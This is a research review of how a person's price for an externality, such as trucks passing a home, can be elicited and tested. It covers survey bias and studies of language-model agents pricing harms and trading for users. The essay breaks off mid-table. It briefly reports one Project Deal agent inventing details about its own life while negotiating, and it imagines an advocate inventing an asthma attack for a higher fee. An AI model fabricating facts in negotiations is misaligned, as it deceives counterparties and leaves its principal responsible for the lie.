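Many surveys now ask only one follow-up question. If the parent refuses $8 and then accepts $14, her price should be somewhere between them. This narrows the range quickly, but it assumes that the same price lies behind both answers. *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, by Herriges and Shogren (1996), notes that first and follow-up answers often imply significantly different values. It proposes a model in which the first amount pulls the second answer towards it:

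price behind second answer = (1 − γ) × price behind first answer + γ × first offer

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of the first offer, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the parent's price is $12, γ is 0.25, and there is no other noise. The advocate could start low or high:

| First offer | Her answer | Price behind second answer | Second offer | Her answer | Range the advocate records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
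| $4 | No | $10 | $11 | Yes | $4 to $11 |
| $20 | Yes | $14 | $13 | No | $13 to $20 |

Neither range includes $12.

Real surveys show similar problems. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*, studied what people in three Taiwanese metropolitan areas would pay for the health benefits of cleaner air. The first amount had a strong influence, and estimates that didn't correct for it were seriously too low. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, describe an earlier analysis of three other surveys. In the Exxon Valdez survey, adding the follow-up question clearly lowered the median willingness to pay. The median also fell in surveys about California wetlands and an Australian conservation zone, but those falls could have been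 due to chance.

People may have sensible reasons for answering inconsistently. Focus groups suggest that some people who agree to pay the first amount see a higher second amount as a sign of government waste, while some who refuse suspect that a lower amount will buy a smaller programme. When an offer rises from $8 to $14, the parent may likewise wonder whether a dirtier truck is coming.

Researchers also can't easily tell from the answers whether starting-point bias is present. A common check is whether estimates differ between people who were asked about different amounts. When Alberini and colleagues simulated surveys, this check often missed bias they had built in. It also gave false alarms when the statistical model assumed the wrong distribution of prices. *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys* proposes a correction that keeps the extra precision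 of the follow-up question, which earlier corrections lost.

An advocate has an option that most surveys don't, because it can question the same person months apart. Suppose she switches from no to yes at $8 when the offers begin at $5, and at $14 when they begin at $20. If the first offer pulls her answers as in the formula:

8 = (1 − γ) × r + γ × 5

14 = (1 − γ) × r + γ × 20

The solution is γ = 0.4 and r = $10. This works if she has one underlying price that stayed the same between the two conversations. If she has no settled price, the equations still give $10.

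Choosing the most informative offers could make the bias worse. Those offers tend to be close to the advocate's current estimate, so if her answers shift towards the offers she sees, they also shift towards that estimate, whether or not it is right. Varying the opening offer at random would reduce this problem, but some questions would be less informative.

### Direct questions and interviews by language models

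The advocate could avoid all this by asking the person for the lowest payment she would accept. Carson and Czajkowski note that a truthful answer would be the value itself, with no need for a model of noise. But many people don't answer, probably because they are used to shops setting the prices. In 1981, Robert Mitchell and Carson tried to help by showing people a card with a range of amounts. A person has no usual price to remember for a harm that nobody has traded, so the amounts on the card may become her main clue.

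A language model can instead hold an open conversation, in which the parent can explain that trucks matter less on school days or that she minds idling engines more than passing ones. The advocate then has to turn what she says into numbers.

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested a similar step on timetables for simulated university students. A small language model was told to describe a student's numerical preferences in a paragraph without exact numbers. A second model read the paragraph and answered about 300 questions about which of two sets of courses the student would prefer. Depending on the models, 72 to 75 per cent of its answers were right. A separate program learned the student's values from these answers and chose five courses. These courses were worth 19 per cent more, by the student's true preferences,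 than those chosen from the student's own error-prone ratings alone. An earlier method that asked students 20 questions directly had gained 14 per cent in the same simulator.

An accuracy of 72 per cent can be enough because the program is designed to allow for mistakes. Soumalias and colleagues prove that the student's true values still fit the answers best, by the measure used in training, if the model is right more than half the time. But a model with high overall accuracy can still make consistent errors on some choices. If an advocate's model nearly always misjudged choices between $8 and $12, more answers would lead the advocate to the wrong price, however well the model did on easier questions.

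Errors in estimated values also matter less when choosing courses than when setting a price. If the program overvalues every set of courses by the same amount, the same set still ranks first, so Soumalias and colleagues needed to learn values only up to a constant. For an advocate, that constant is the bias b, and an error of $4 changes which trucks come. Soumalias and colleagues also found that the model was less accurate when a choice depended on weighing numbers against each other. In a brief trial, a stronger model raised overall accuracy above 80 per cent.

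A language model can also choose its own questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) had models list possible answers, discard any that conflicted with earlier replies, and ask the question with the highest expected information gain. Discarding answers was necessary because the models, including GPT-4o, kept suggesting ones that the replies had ruled out, and became too confident too early. In 20 Questions, GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals this way, compared with 45 when researchers simply told it to ask informative questions.

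Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on film tastes, asking each of 200 imaginary users five multiple-choice questions. It improved the recommendations, but just picking the question whose answer was hardest to predict did not. The parent's answer to "Would you mind a truck more on Tuesday or Wednesday?" may be hard to predict only because she doesn't care which day it comes.

In both studies, language models played the people, and the researchers had written down the correct preferences before the first question. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 real people bargained in groups of three to trade coloured chips. The groups gained significantly more in total when members could let an AI agent trade for them, but the researchers had told each participant what every chip was worth to them. None of these tests shows whether a language model can find the price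 of a harm that a person has never had to value.

### Purchases, moves and similar people

Past purchases involve real money. Shahidi and colleagues note that recommendation systems already predict preferences from billions of online choices, but each system works in a narrow area. Netflix's system can't recommend financial products, even if viewing habits contain some information about a person's preferences for them. An advocate with access to all of the parent's accounts could use data from more areas, but it would find no purchase or sale of a truck's passage.

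Suppose her $200 air purifier will last four years, and 500 trucks a year pass her window. If she bought it only because of the trucks, protection was worth at least 10 cents a truck to her. The purchase is weak evidence for or against a price of $8, because someone willing to pay $2,000 would also pay $200 if that was what the shop charged. If she bought it partly for pollen, the minimum is lower than 10 cents.

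Where she lives may give an upper limit on her price. Suppose she turned down a similar flat on a quiet street for $100 a month more, and her own street has 200 more trucks a month. If the flats were otherwise the same, she would pay less than 50 cents a truck to avoid them. But she may have chosen her flat for its school, or before her son developed asthma. Both examples also concern what she would pay, and her willingness to accept (WTA) could be far higher. Carson and Czajkowski add that some values don't show up in markets at all. She may be glad that children on the next street have clean air without this affecting anything she buys.

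The advocate can also start from what it knows about similar people. Statisticians often do this with a hierarchical model, which jointly estimates each person's value and the spread of values across the group. *What is in a Price?* (2025) applies such models to willingness to pay. Suppose similar parents have an average price of $12, with a typical spread of $4. This parent's few answers point to $20, with a typical error of $4. The two sources are equally precise, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at $16. If further answers still point to $20 but reduce the error to $1, the estimate rises to about $19.50.

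This reduces the number of questions, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. A mother whose son has severe asthma would start with too low a price unless the advocate knew about his condition and had data on similar children. If the advocate grouped people by income, families in poor districts could start with low prices because their neighbours had needed the cash. If nobody in the group has sold access to their street, the average also comes from stated prices. When all the parents add $4 through haggling, pooling their answers gives a precise estimate that is $4 too high.

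Combining different kinds of evidence leaves the same problem. Suppose a direct question gives $14, adaptive offers give $11 and similar parents suggest $9. Each figure is her true price plus its own bias:

14 = r + b₁

11 = r + b₂

9 = r + b₃

These are three equations with four unknowns. The direct question gives a figure $3 higher than the offers do, but the advocate can't tell from the equations which of the two is closer to her true price. A fourth source would add another equation but also another unknown. If the advocate assumes the offers are unbiased, it estimates her price at $11. If it averages the three figures, it gets $11.33, which is right only if the biases cancel out.

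## How well do current AI models price harms for the people they act for?

Before the parent tells her advocate anything, its estimate of her price for a truck has to come from the language model it runs on. That model was trained on a lot of text about wages, refunds and sick children, so its first estimate could be reasonable. Researchers have mostly tested these estimates on everyday inconveniences like waiting and walking, which are easier to price than diesel fumes.

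### Prices for a stranger

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026) tested how six models from 2024 decide, on behalf of an unnamed user, whether to accept an inconvenience in return for money. In one scenario, the user has just arrived for an appointment and can get some of the money back by waiting. The user has no other plans that day, and the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom. In the other scenarios, the user could walk to a new location, wait longer for a meal when there is no food in the house, or take an electric shock that hurts but isn't dangerous. The models had to answer yes or no and could not ask the user anything.

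The researchers offered between 10 cents and €1,000 for each inconvenience and repeated every offer five times. They then fitted the same curve as in the random utility model and took the payment that a model would accept half the time as its price:

| Model | An hour's wait | A 5 km walk | An hour's wait for food | A shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
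| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Among the models, the highest price for an hour's wait is 55 times the lowest. Suppose a user would need at least €5 to accept the wait. An agent running on Gemini would accept €1, leaving the user €4 worse off. An agent running on Claude would usually turn down €8, and the user would miss a €3 gain.

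The models also differ on which harms are worse. Claude's price for the wait was twice GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's price for the shock was 31 times Claude's. A user who noticed that Claude's price for waiting was too high therefore couldn't fix the problem by scaling down all its prices.

Some of the prices do make sense together. Every model except Mixtral set a higher price for waiting hungry than for sitting in a waiting room. Cedro and colleagues also point out that a 5 km walk takes about an hour, and that five of the six models priced the walk and the wait at a similar level. They count Gemini among the five, although its price for the walk was 13 times its price for the wait. Llama's prices, like those of many survey respondents, barely changed with the size of the harm. Its price was 96 cents for one hour and about €1 for up to five.

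Every model undervalued or refused free money in at least one scenario, and some turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, a typical reply was that the offer looked suspicious. People are often wary of free money too. DeepSeek tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, even when it accepted similar amounts.

The prices also changed with details that should hardly matter. The researchers rewrote the hour's wait in ten ways, including these five:

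| Version | Gemini | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Mixtral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| User writes in the first person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| Model reasons before answering | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| In French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| In Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
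| In Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |

Llama's price hardly changed until the researchers wrote in another language. Mixtral would make an English speaker wait in exchange for €8, but would not make a Dutch speaker wait even for €1,000. Cedro and colleagues doubt that the cost of living explains these differences, because the pattern across languages doesn't fit. In one case, altering a single space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no.

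Reasoning before answering removed many of the odd refusals of free money and round sums. It also lowered every model's price and blurred the cutoff between accepting and refusing. A model that reasons may therefore make fewer obvious mistakes without getting any closer to what the user wants.

The test had no real user, so nobody can say which price was right. But the prices differ so much that most of the models would be badly wrong for any particular person. The test was also harsher than real life in one way, because a sensible assistant would ask the user before making anyone wait.

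### Newer models and 193 countries

Some of the same researchers later tried the hour's wait on five newer models. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, changed only the user's country and the wording, and offered between $1 and $25. These are the average prices for users in Africa and Europe across three wordings:

| Model | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
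| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

These prices are closer together than those of the older models, partly because He and colleagues counted any price above $25 as $25 and any price below $1 as $1, so no two models could differ by more than a factor of 25. The upper limit also makes it impossible to tell how extreme some of the answers were. With two of the wordings, Mistral's average price for each continent was between $9 and $18. With the third, its price was $25 for all 193 countries, so its actual answers could have been $25 or far more. Claude Haiku also reached $25 for most countries with that wording.

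A country's average income is a reasonable starting point for pricing someone's time, since an hour away from work costs more where wages are higher. Income alone accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation between countries in the prices set by DeepSeek and GLM. Differences in people's patience, as measured by a survey, accounted for less than 30 per cent in every model. He and colleagues take no position on whether unequal prices are fair. But if models priced fumes in the same way, advocates would accept less money to let trucks in where families earn less, even if the fumes harmed children's lungs just as much.

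### A few facts about the user

An advocate should do better if it knows more about its principal than just her country. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use facts about a person when choosing hotel rooms. Each model chose one room from each of 240 pairs in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the floor and access to the hotel's club, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night.

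The researchers worked out how much each model was in effect willing to pay for a feature:

implied WTP = weight of the feature in the model's choices / weight of price

With no information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B valued club access at HK$1,874, GPT-4o at HK$1,349 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at HK$849. An earlier study of people's choices found a value of HK$437. Reusens and colleagues use the human figure only for comparison, because no single value is right for every traveller.

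Llama's value for club access was high partly because of how the club was described. It was the only feature with a long description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers shortened the description to mention only access, Llama's value fell to HK$864. A delivery company could exploit this by describing its quiet new engines at length and its fumes only briefly.

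The researchers then gave the models three of the user's past choices. If the user had picked the more expensive room every time, the implied value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. In all three models it exceeded HK$8,500, more than five times the HK$1,600 price difference between the cheapest and most expensive rooms. Choosing the more expensive room shows only that its extra features were worth at least the difference in price, so these choices don't justify such a high value.

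Such a high figure means that the models had almost stopped giving weight to the price, because the formula divides by that weight. Bayes' rule suggests a more cautious response to a few choices. The advocate that thought the parent's price was equally likely to be $4, $8, $12 or $16 would raise its average estimate from $10 to about $14.65 after she refused $10 three times, but it would still treat $12 as a real possibility.

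A single past choice could even move a model's valuations in the wrong direction. When GPT-4o was given one clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room, its valuations rose for every feature except the minibar.

Descriptions of the user had even stronger effects. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95 per cent of the time. For a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night. The models followed each description so closely that they nearly stopped weighing comfort against money, which is the advocate's main task, although the student had asked for a cheap trip and ignoring the price makes some sense when someone else is paying. An advocate like this might refuse every truck if the parent mentions that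 her son's health comes first, or let them all in if she mentions that money is tight.

Reusens and colleagues also tried several smaller models but left them out of the main results. Among other problems, some kept choosing whichever room came first, or seemed to prefer paying more.

### Predicting what one person will say

The hotel guests were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the models had represented them accurately. Researchers can make that check with a digital twin, a model that uses a real person's earlier answers to predict her later ones.

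Many of these studies use Twin-2K-500, a survey in which 2,058 people answered 500 questions on subjects such as personality, values and spending. Participants also said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price, such as 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. The researchers asked about the products again in a later round.

In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had models predict these purchase decisions. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, read each person's full survey and got 57 per cent of the answers right in the first round and 56 per cent in the second. A coin toss would get half right, and always guessing the more common answer might do better. The full-sized GPT-5.4 and two other models, reading the same surveys, did not significantly improve on this in both rounds.

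Deng and colleagues then used a language model to find the seven survey questions that mattered most. Four were about restraint in spending, such as "Do you have trouble limiting your spending?", and three were about wanting distinctive brands. Using only the answers to these questions and some rules about when to apply them, GPT-5.4 nano got 62 per cent right in the first round and 63 per cent in the second. The test used 30 people and 20 products that had been set aside, so the program had not learned from them. The sample was small, and the true gain in the first round could be between about 1.5 and 8.6 percentage points. Still, the seven answers seem to have been more useful than the whole survey.

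People gave the same answer in both rounds 85 per cent of the time. A very good model could score higher than this, although Deng and colleagues treat it as a ceiling. If each person departs from her usual answer at random 8 per cent of the time, her answers in two rounds will match about 85 per cent of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

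These accuracy figures don't show how much money the mistakes would cost. A model that wrongly predicts someone will buy juice at $9.43 does little harm if she would have paid $9.40, and more if she would have paid only $2. An advocate that is right about 62 per cent of trucks could be tolerable if its mistakes were all on close calls. The test counts every mistake equally, so it can't show whether they were.

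Reorganising a person's survey answers improves predictions only a little. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, turned the surveys of 100 people into profiles with three parts: background, how the person makes decisions, and what she values. Compared with the full survey, the profiles raised overall accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points in two small models. The part on values, which included budgets, attitudes to risk and earlier answers about willingness to pay, mattered most. Adding it to the other two parts made purchase predictions 3.4 points more accurate in one model and 2.6 in the other. Adding the decision-making part made no clear difference to those predictions, and neither did letting the program draw bolder conclusions from each survey.

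This suggests that the parent's advocate would do better to ask about her budget and her son's asthma than to guess from her age, job and personality. The values section also gave the models more text, so its length may explain part of the gain. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that digital twins given extensive survey answers were no more accurate than twins given only demographics.

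*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) comes closer to studying an externality, because it asks about something companies do to people. About 1,200 Americans each rated how badly one of six online advertising practices violated privacy, and then a digital twin of each person answered the same question. The average ratings put the six practices in a similar order for people and twins, with a correlation of 0.88. But within three of the practices, the correlation between people's ratings and their own twins' ratings was close to zero. The other three practices didn't use people's past behaviour, and every twin gave them the lowest possible rating, so no correlation could be calculated.

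So the twins predicted fairly well which practices people dislike most, but could barely predict who minds them more. An advocate with this weakness might predict that trucks bother people more than bicycles do, but not that the parent minds trucks more than a neighbour who likes engines does. The twins also rated the violations as less serious than the people did, and an advocate that made the same mistake with fumes would accept too low a price for them.

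### Agents that interviewed the people they acted for

Twins work from surveys that somebody else designed, but an advocate could interview its principal before bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then wrote listings and haggled with one another in the company's messaging system, without checking back with anyone. In the version of the market where the deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to hand over the goods.

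Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But the agents had asked sellers for their prices rather than working them out, and some of the answers may have included a margin for haggling. Sellers who wanted their agents to bargain aggressively named asking prices about $26 higher on average, in a market where the median item sold for $12. Their items sold for only about $6 more, and Anthropic attributes nearly all of that to the higher asking prices.

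These sellers may have owned better things, but if so, the difference in sale prices might have been larger. They may also have inflated their prices, and an agent would struggle to tell from a ten-minute interview whether a bicycle is valuable or its owner is asking too much. The agent could then add its own margin to the inflated price, as the parent's advocate would if the parent said $14 instead of $8.

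Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment in two of the four versions of the market, giving each person an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. When the same item sold more than once across the four versions, Opus got $2.68 more for it on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35.

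People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Participants also ranked their results from all four versions without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

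The ruby's owner could have been content with $35 and still have missed out on $30. The parent would have even less information to judge by, because she can't easily tell how much harm the fumes did. Her saying she is happy with her advocate is therefore weak evidence that it has her price right.

One participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found this a little uncanny, because Claude had worked out his taste from so little information. But a second snowboard is usually much less useful than the first, and the agent hadn't learned that he already had one. An advocate could make a similar mistake by pricing the tenth truck of the night the same as the first.

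Another agent made up details about its life, including a move to a new home, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a person chatting online. An advocate that did this might invent an asthma attack to get a higher fee, and the parent would be responsible for the lie.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly what an agent learns from an interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

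After a five-minute chat, the agent agreed with the person it represented about which of two books was better in 61 per cent of the possible pairs from a set of ten, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and a longer one might do better. It also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

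Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model had a larger effect than the instructions on how well an agent negotiated. A parent might gain more by switching to a stronger model than by telling her advocate to bargain hard, but the stronger model would still need information about what she wants.

Even a perfect ranking would not give the advocate a price, as the noise experiments showed. Books are also a fairly easy case, because readers already know a good deal about what they like, but the parent may never have thought about how one truck a night compares with five in the afternoon.

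### Tests that give the agent its price

Tests of how well AI agents negotiate usually avoid this problem by giving the agent its reservation price. Anthropic notes that recent economic research on bargaining between AI agents tends to use imaginary items or synthetic data. Researchers can then decide what each item is worth, tell the agent, and score it on how much better it does than that. Zhu and colleagues likewise set the value of every chip in advance, even though the players were people.

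This is a fair way to measure bargaining skill, but a good score doesn't show that an agent would serve its principal well. Suppose two agents both start with a minimum of $8 for a truck. The first gets $14 and the second $11, so the first scores higher. Now suppose they work for a parent whose true price is $16. The first agent wrongly thinks her price is $8 and accepts $14, which leaves her $2 worse off. The second has learned that her price is $16 and turns the truck away, so she loses nothing.

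None of these studies compares an agent's estimate of a person's willingness to accept (WTA) a real externality with that person's later choice with real money at stake. The studies of waiting and hotel rooms had no real users. The digital twins predicted hypothetical purchases and ratings of privacy, and the book rankings involved no payment. Project Deal came closest, because people gave up their own belongings for real money. But its sellers named their own asking prices, and a completed sale doesn't show the least the owner would have taken.

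## How could a learned price be tested when the true one is unknown?

Nobody can look up the price the parent would truly accept for a truck, so nobody can check her advocate's estimate against it. Economists have the same problem when they value the harm from oil spills and dirty rivers. Over several decades they have developed validity tests, which check whether answers measure the intended value even when that value is unknown. Most of these tests check for signs that an answer can't be right. For example, an advocate that sets a lower price for two trucks than for one has made a mistake, whatever the true price is.

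An advocate can make mistakes because the parent's own answers conflict or because the model infers the wrong price from sensible answers. A useful test has to tell these apart, since conflicting answers call for another conversation with her and a wrong inference calls for a better model.

### Bias, noise and three kinds of validity

Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, use "validity" to mean low bias and "reliability" to mean low variability. Suppose the parent's true price is $8. One advocate estimates it at $12 every time. Another estimates $2, $8 and $14 on three different days. The first is reliable but biased, and the second is right on average but unreliable. Their typical errors are:

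typical error = √(bias² + variance)

This comes to $4 for the first advocate and $4.90 for the second, so the biased advocate is usually closer. Johnston and colleagues accept that some bias may be impossible to remove and that how much bias people can tolerate depends on the decision.

Content validity concerns whether the question and the rest of the procedure suit their purpose. The question "How much for a truck?" has poor content validity if the advocate doesn't mention the engine, the hour or how long the truck will idle. The parent could answer consistently while picturing the wrong truck. Survey researchers look for such problems by trying out their questions on small groups, and Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six groups for most studies. An advocate could ask the parent to describe the truck she had in mind.

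Construct validity concerns whether answers vary with other things as theory or common sense predicts. Someone who dislikes noise should want more money for an hour of drilling than for ten minutes, and less if she will be out. One form, convergent validity, is agreement between two measures of the same value. A researcher might compare what people say they would pay for a quiet street with how much more flats on quiet streets cost. If the two figures differ, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both could be wrong in the same direction.

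Criterion validity is how well an answer matches a measure that is presumably closer to the truth. If the parent says she needs $12 to put up with a truck's fumes, somebody can offer her a real $9 and see whether she takes it. Johnston and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether real payments in experiments are closer to the truth or just one more measure. The disagreement matters for an advocate because a sale on a hurried morning shows only what she would take that day, which may be less than her considered price.

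### Rules for surveys

The best-known rules come from the panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) convened after the Exxon Valdez spill. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, reasoned that outside checks on such values are usually impossible, so consistency is the least one should demand. Their main rules for a survey were:

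- Ask what people would pay, rather than what they would accept.
- Ask for a yes-or-no vote on a programme with a stated cost, rather than for a figure.
- Interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face.
- Describe the damage accurately, and remind people of similar places that remain unharmed.
- Let people decline to vote, and ask the others why they voted as they did.
- Repeat the survey with new people at different times, and treat a clear trend as a warning.
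- When in doubt, choose the option that gives a lower value.

The panel put the burden of proof on whoever designed the survey. It would call the findings unreliable if many people didn't respond, misunderstood the task or doubted that the damaged area would fully recover. The same applied if people couldn't explain their votes by referring to the programme's cost or value, or if the values didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage. This last requirement made scope tests a standard part of such surveys.

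The panel preferred willingness to pay (WTP) because it expected people to exaggerate the compensation they needed, and because it wanted any errors to understate the damages. The parent is selling, so her advocate could use the yes-or-no format and the question about reasons without using WTP.

The panel also rejected asking one person about several sizes of harm, but that is the only way an advocate can run a scope test. The best the advocate can do is leave weeks between the questions, so that the parent may have forgotten her first answer.

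A less famous suggestion suits an advocate better. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, so Arrow and colleagues proposed that the government carefully value a few standard oil spills, and that later surveys ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than a standard one. They also suggested research on comparisons with familiar goods, such as clothes or small household appliances. An advocate could likewise ask the parent whether a night truck is worse than an hour of her neighbour's drilling. In the noise experiments, people's rankings stayed consistent even when their prices did not. But the comparison could give her a price for one harm only if she already had a trustworthy price for the other.

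Johnston and eleven colleagues updated the rules in 2017 with 23 recommendations. They no longer treat WTP as the default and say the decision at hand should generally determine the measure, although questions about accepting money are harder to design and more people reject them. They prefer to ask each person a single yes-or-no question, since further questions can give people reasons to answer strategically. Researchers who ask several should put them in random order, which is especially important for an advocate because it has to ask many questions.

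They also recommend including a core set of validity tests in every study and not judging a study by any one result. If an advocate's developer runs seven independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, even a person with perfectly settled preferences has a 30 per cent chance of failing at least one.

Their advice to judge validity from a whole sample rather than from individual answers is the hardest to apply to an advocate. The developer could test its advocates on thousands of users, but the average price could be right even if every user's price were wrong. This would happen if the advocates set half the users' prices $4 too high and the other half's $4 too low.

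### What the tests show about people

Zawojska and Czajkowski, reviewing the many tests of contingent valuation, describe the overall conclusions about its validity as mixed.

The NOAA panel reviewed studies that compared hypothetical answers with real payments, and the results were mostly discouraging. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they did when they got the chance. In a study about keeping enough water in two Montana rivers for rare fish, more people agreed to give money when the gift was imaginary. Those who agreed offered similar amounts either way, so the error was mainly in how many people would give. Even a survey about strawberries overstated how many people would buy them, by as much as 50 per cent at some prices. The hunters who priced their goose permits without real money also asked for too much.

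Surveys look more accurate when compared with real votes. Carson reports that they predict the results of nearly identical ballot proposals well, and understate support if researchers count undecided people as voting no. However, there are only a few such comparisons, and a vote shows how many people accept one proposed cost rather than each voter's own price.

There is much more evidence on convergent validity. In 1996, Carson and his colleagues published 616 comparisons of survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish or how much more they pay for houses in pleasant places. The ratio of survey to behavioural value averaged 0.89, with a margin of error from 0.81 to 0.96. The median ratio was 0.75, so in half of the comparisons the survey value was at least a quarter lower. The two kinds of value had a correlation of 0.78.

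These figures count against the idea that survey answers are random. But Carson himself sees clear publication bias. Published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers on both sides could pick results that suited them. The comparisons also concern average values for different goods. Both methods can rank a good fishing site above a poor one and still give different estimates of how much a particular angler values the good site.

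Reliability is less controversial. Johnston and colleagues consider the reliability of survey values established, citing four studies published between 1989 and 2015. The Twin-2K-500 survey fits that view, since people gave the same answers to 85 per cent of its purchase questions when asked again. Values can also change for good reasons. Loureiro and Loomis (2017) found that people in Spain valued the effects of an oil spill less when surveyed in 2009 than in 2006. They attributed the fall to the recession. The parent's price could fall because her son has a better inhaler.

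Repeating a question is a weak test if the parent remembers what she said last time. The test is also easy to pass when estimates are imprecise. Suppose an advocate estimates her price from four answers in March and another four in June, and the noise in her answers, s, is $2. Each estimate then has a typical error of about $2. The two must differ by more than about $5.50 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so estimates of $8 and $13 would pass. With 100 answers each time, a difference of $1.10 would raise doubts.

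### Six models advise a household

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these ideas to language models. They used a water-quality survey, published in 2023, that Kling helped write. It asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on plans for cleaner water, each paid for by a yearly tax for five years.

Alexander and Kling had each model advise a household of four on how to vote because the adviser role makes the tests stricter. A person who offers less money for more clean water may have found the question difficult, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake, and this standard is also appropriate for an advocate.

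The survey rated water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). One plan improved all the water in an area by one level. Another brought all of it to Level 3 or better, and a third brought it to Level 2 or better, which includes everything in the Level 3 plan and more. Each plan could cover the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its local waters), a distant watershed of the same size, or the whole region, which was about 25 times as large and included the home.

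For each of these nine combinations, six models voted at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year and at household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. The models could reason before voting. Alexander and Kling asked each model every question ten times, which produced 16,200 votes, only two of them unreadable. They defined a model's price as the lowest tax that got less than half the votes. Before the second of two rounds, they recorded their predictions about income and the whole region.

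The most basic prediction is that support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even when a household earning $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the cost of improving a distant watershed, but voted to improve the household's own at almost any cost. Only the two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded clearly to cost throughout. At $3,000, their support was 0 and 8 per cent respectively.

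The other predictions were easier to meet. The models priced the Level 2 plan below the Level 3 plan only once, which chance could explain. They never priced the distant watershed above the household's own in 33 comparisons, and their prices never fell as income rose in 69 comparisons. The whole region should be worth at least as much as the watershed it contains, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o priced it lower in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score.

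They then compared the models' prices with those of the people in the original survey. These are the estimates for improving water by one level, in dollars a year at an income of $75,000:

| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
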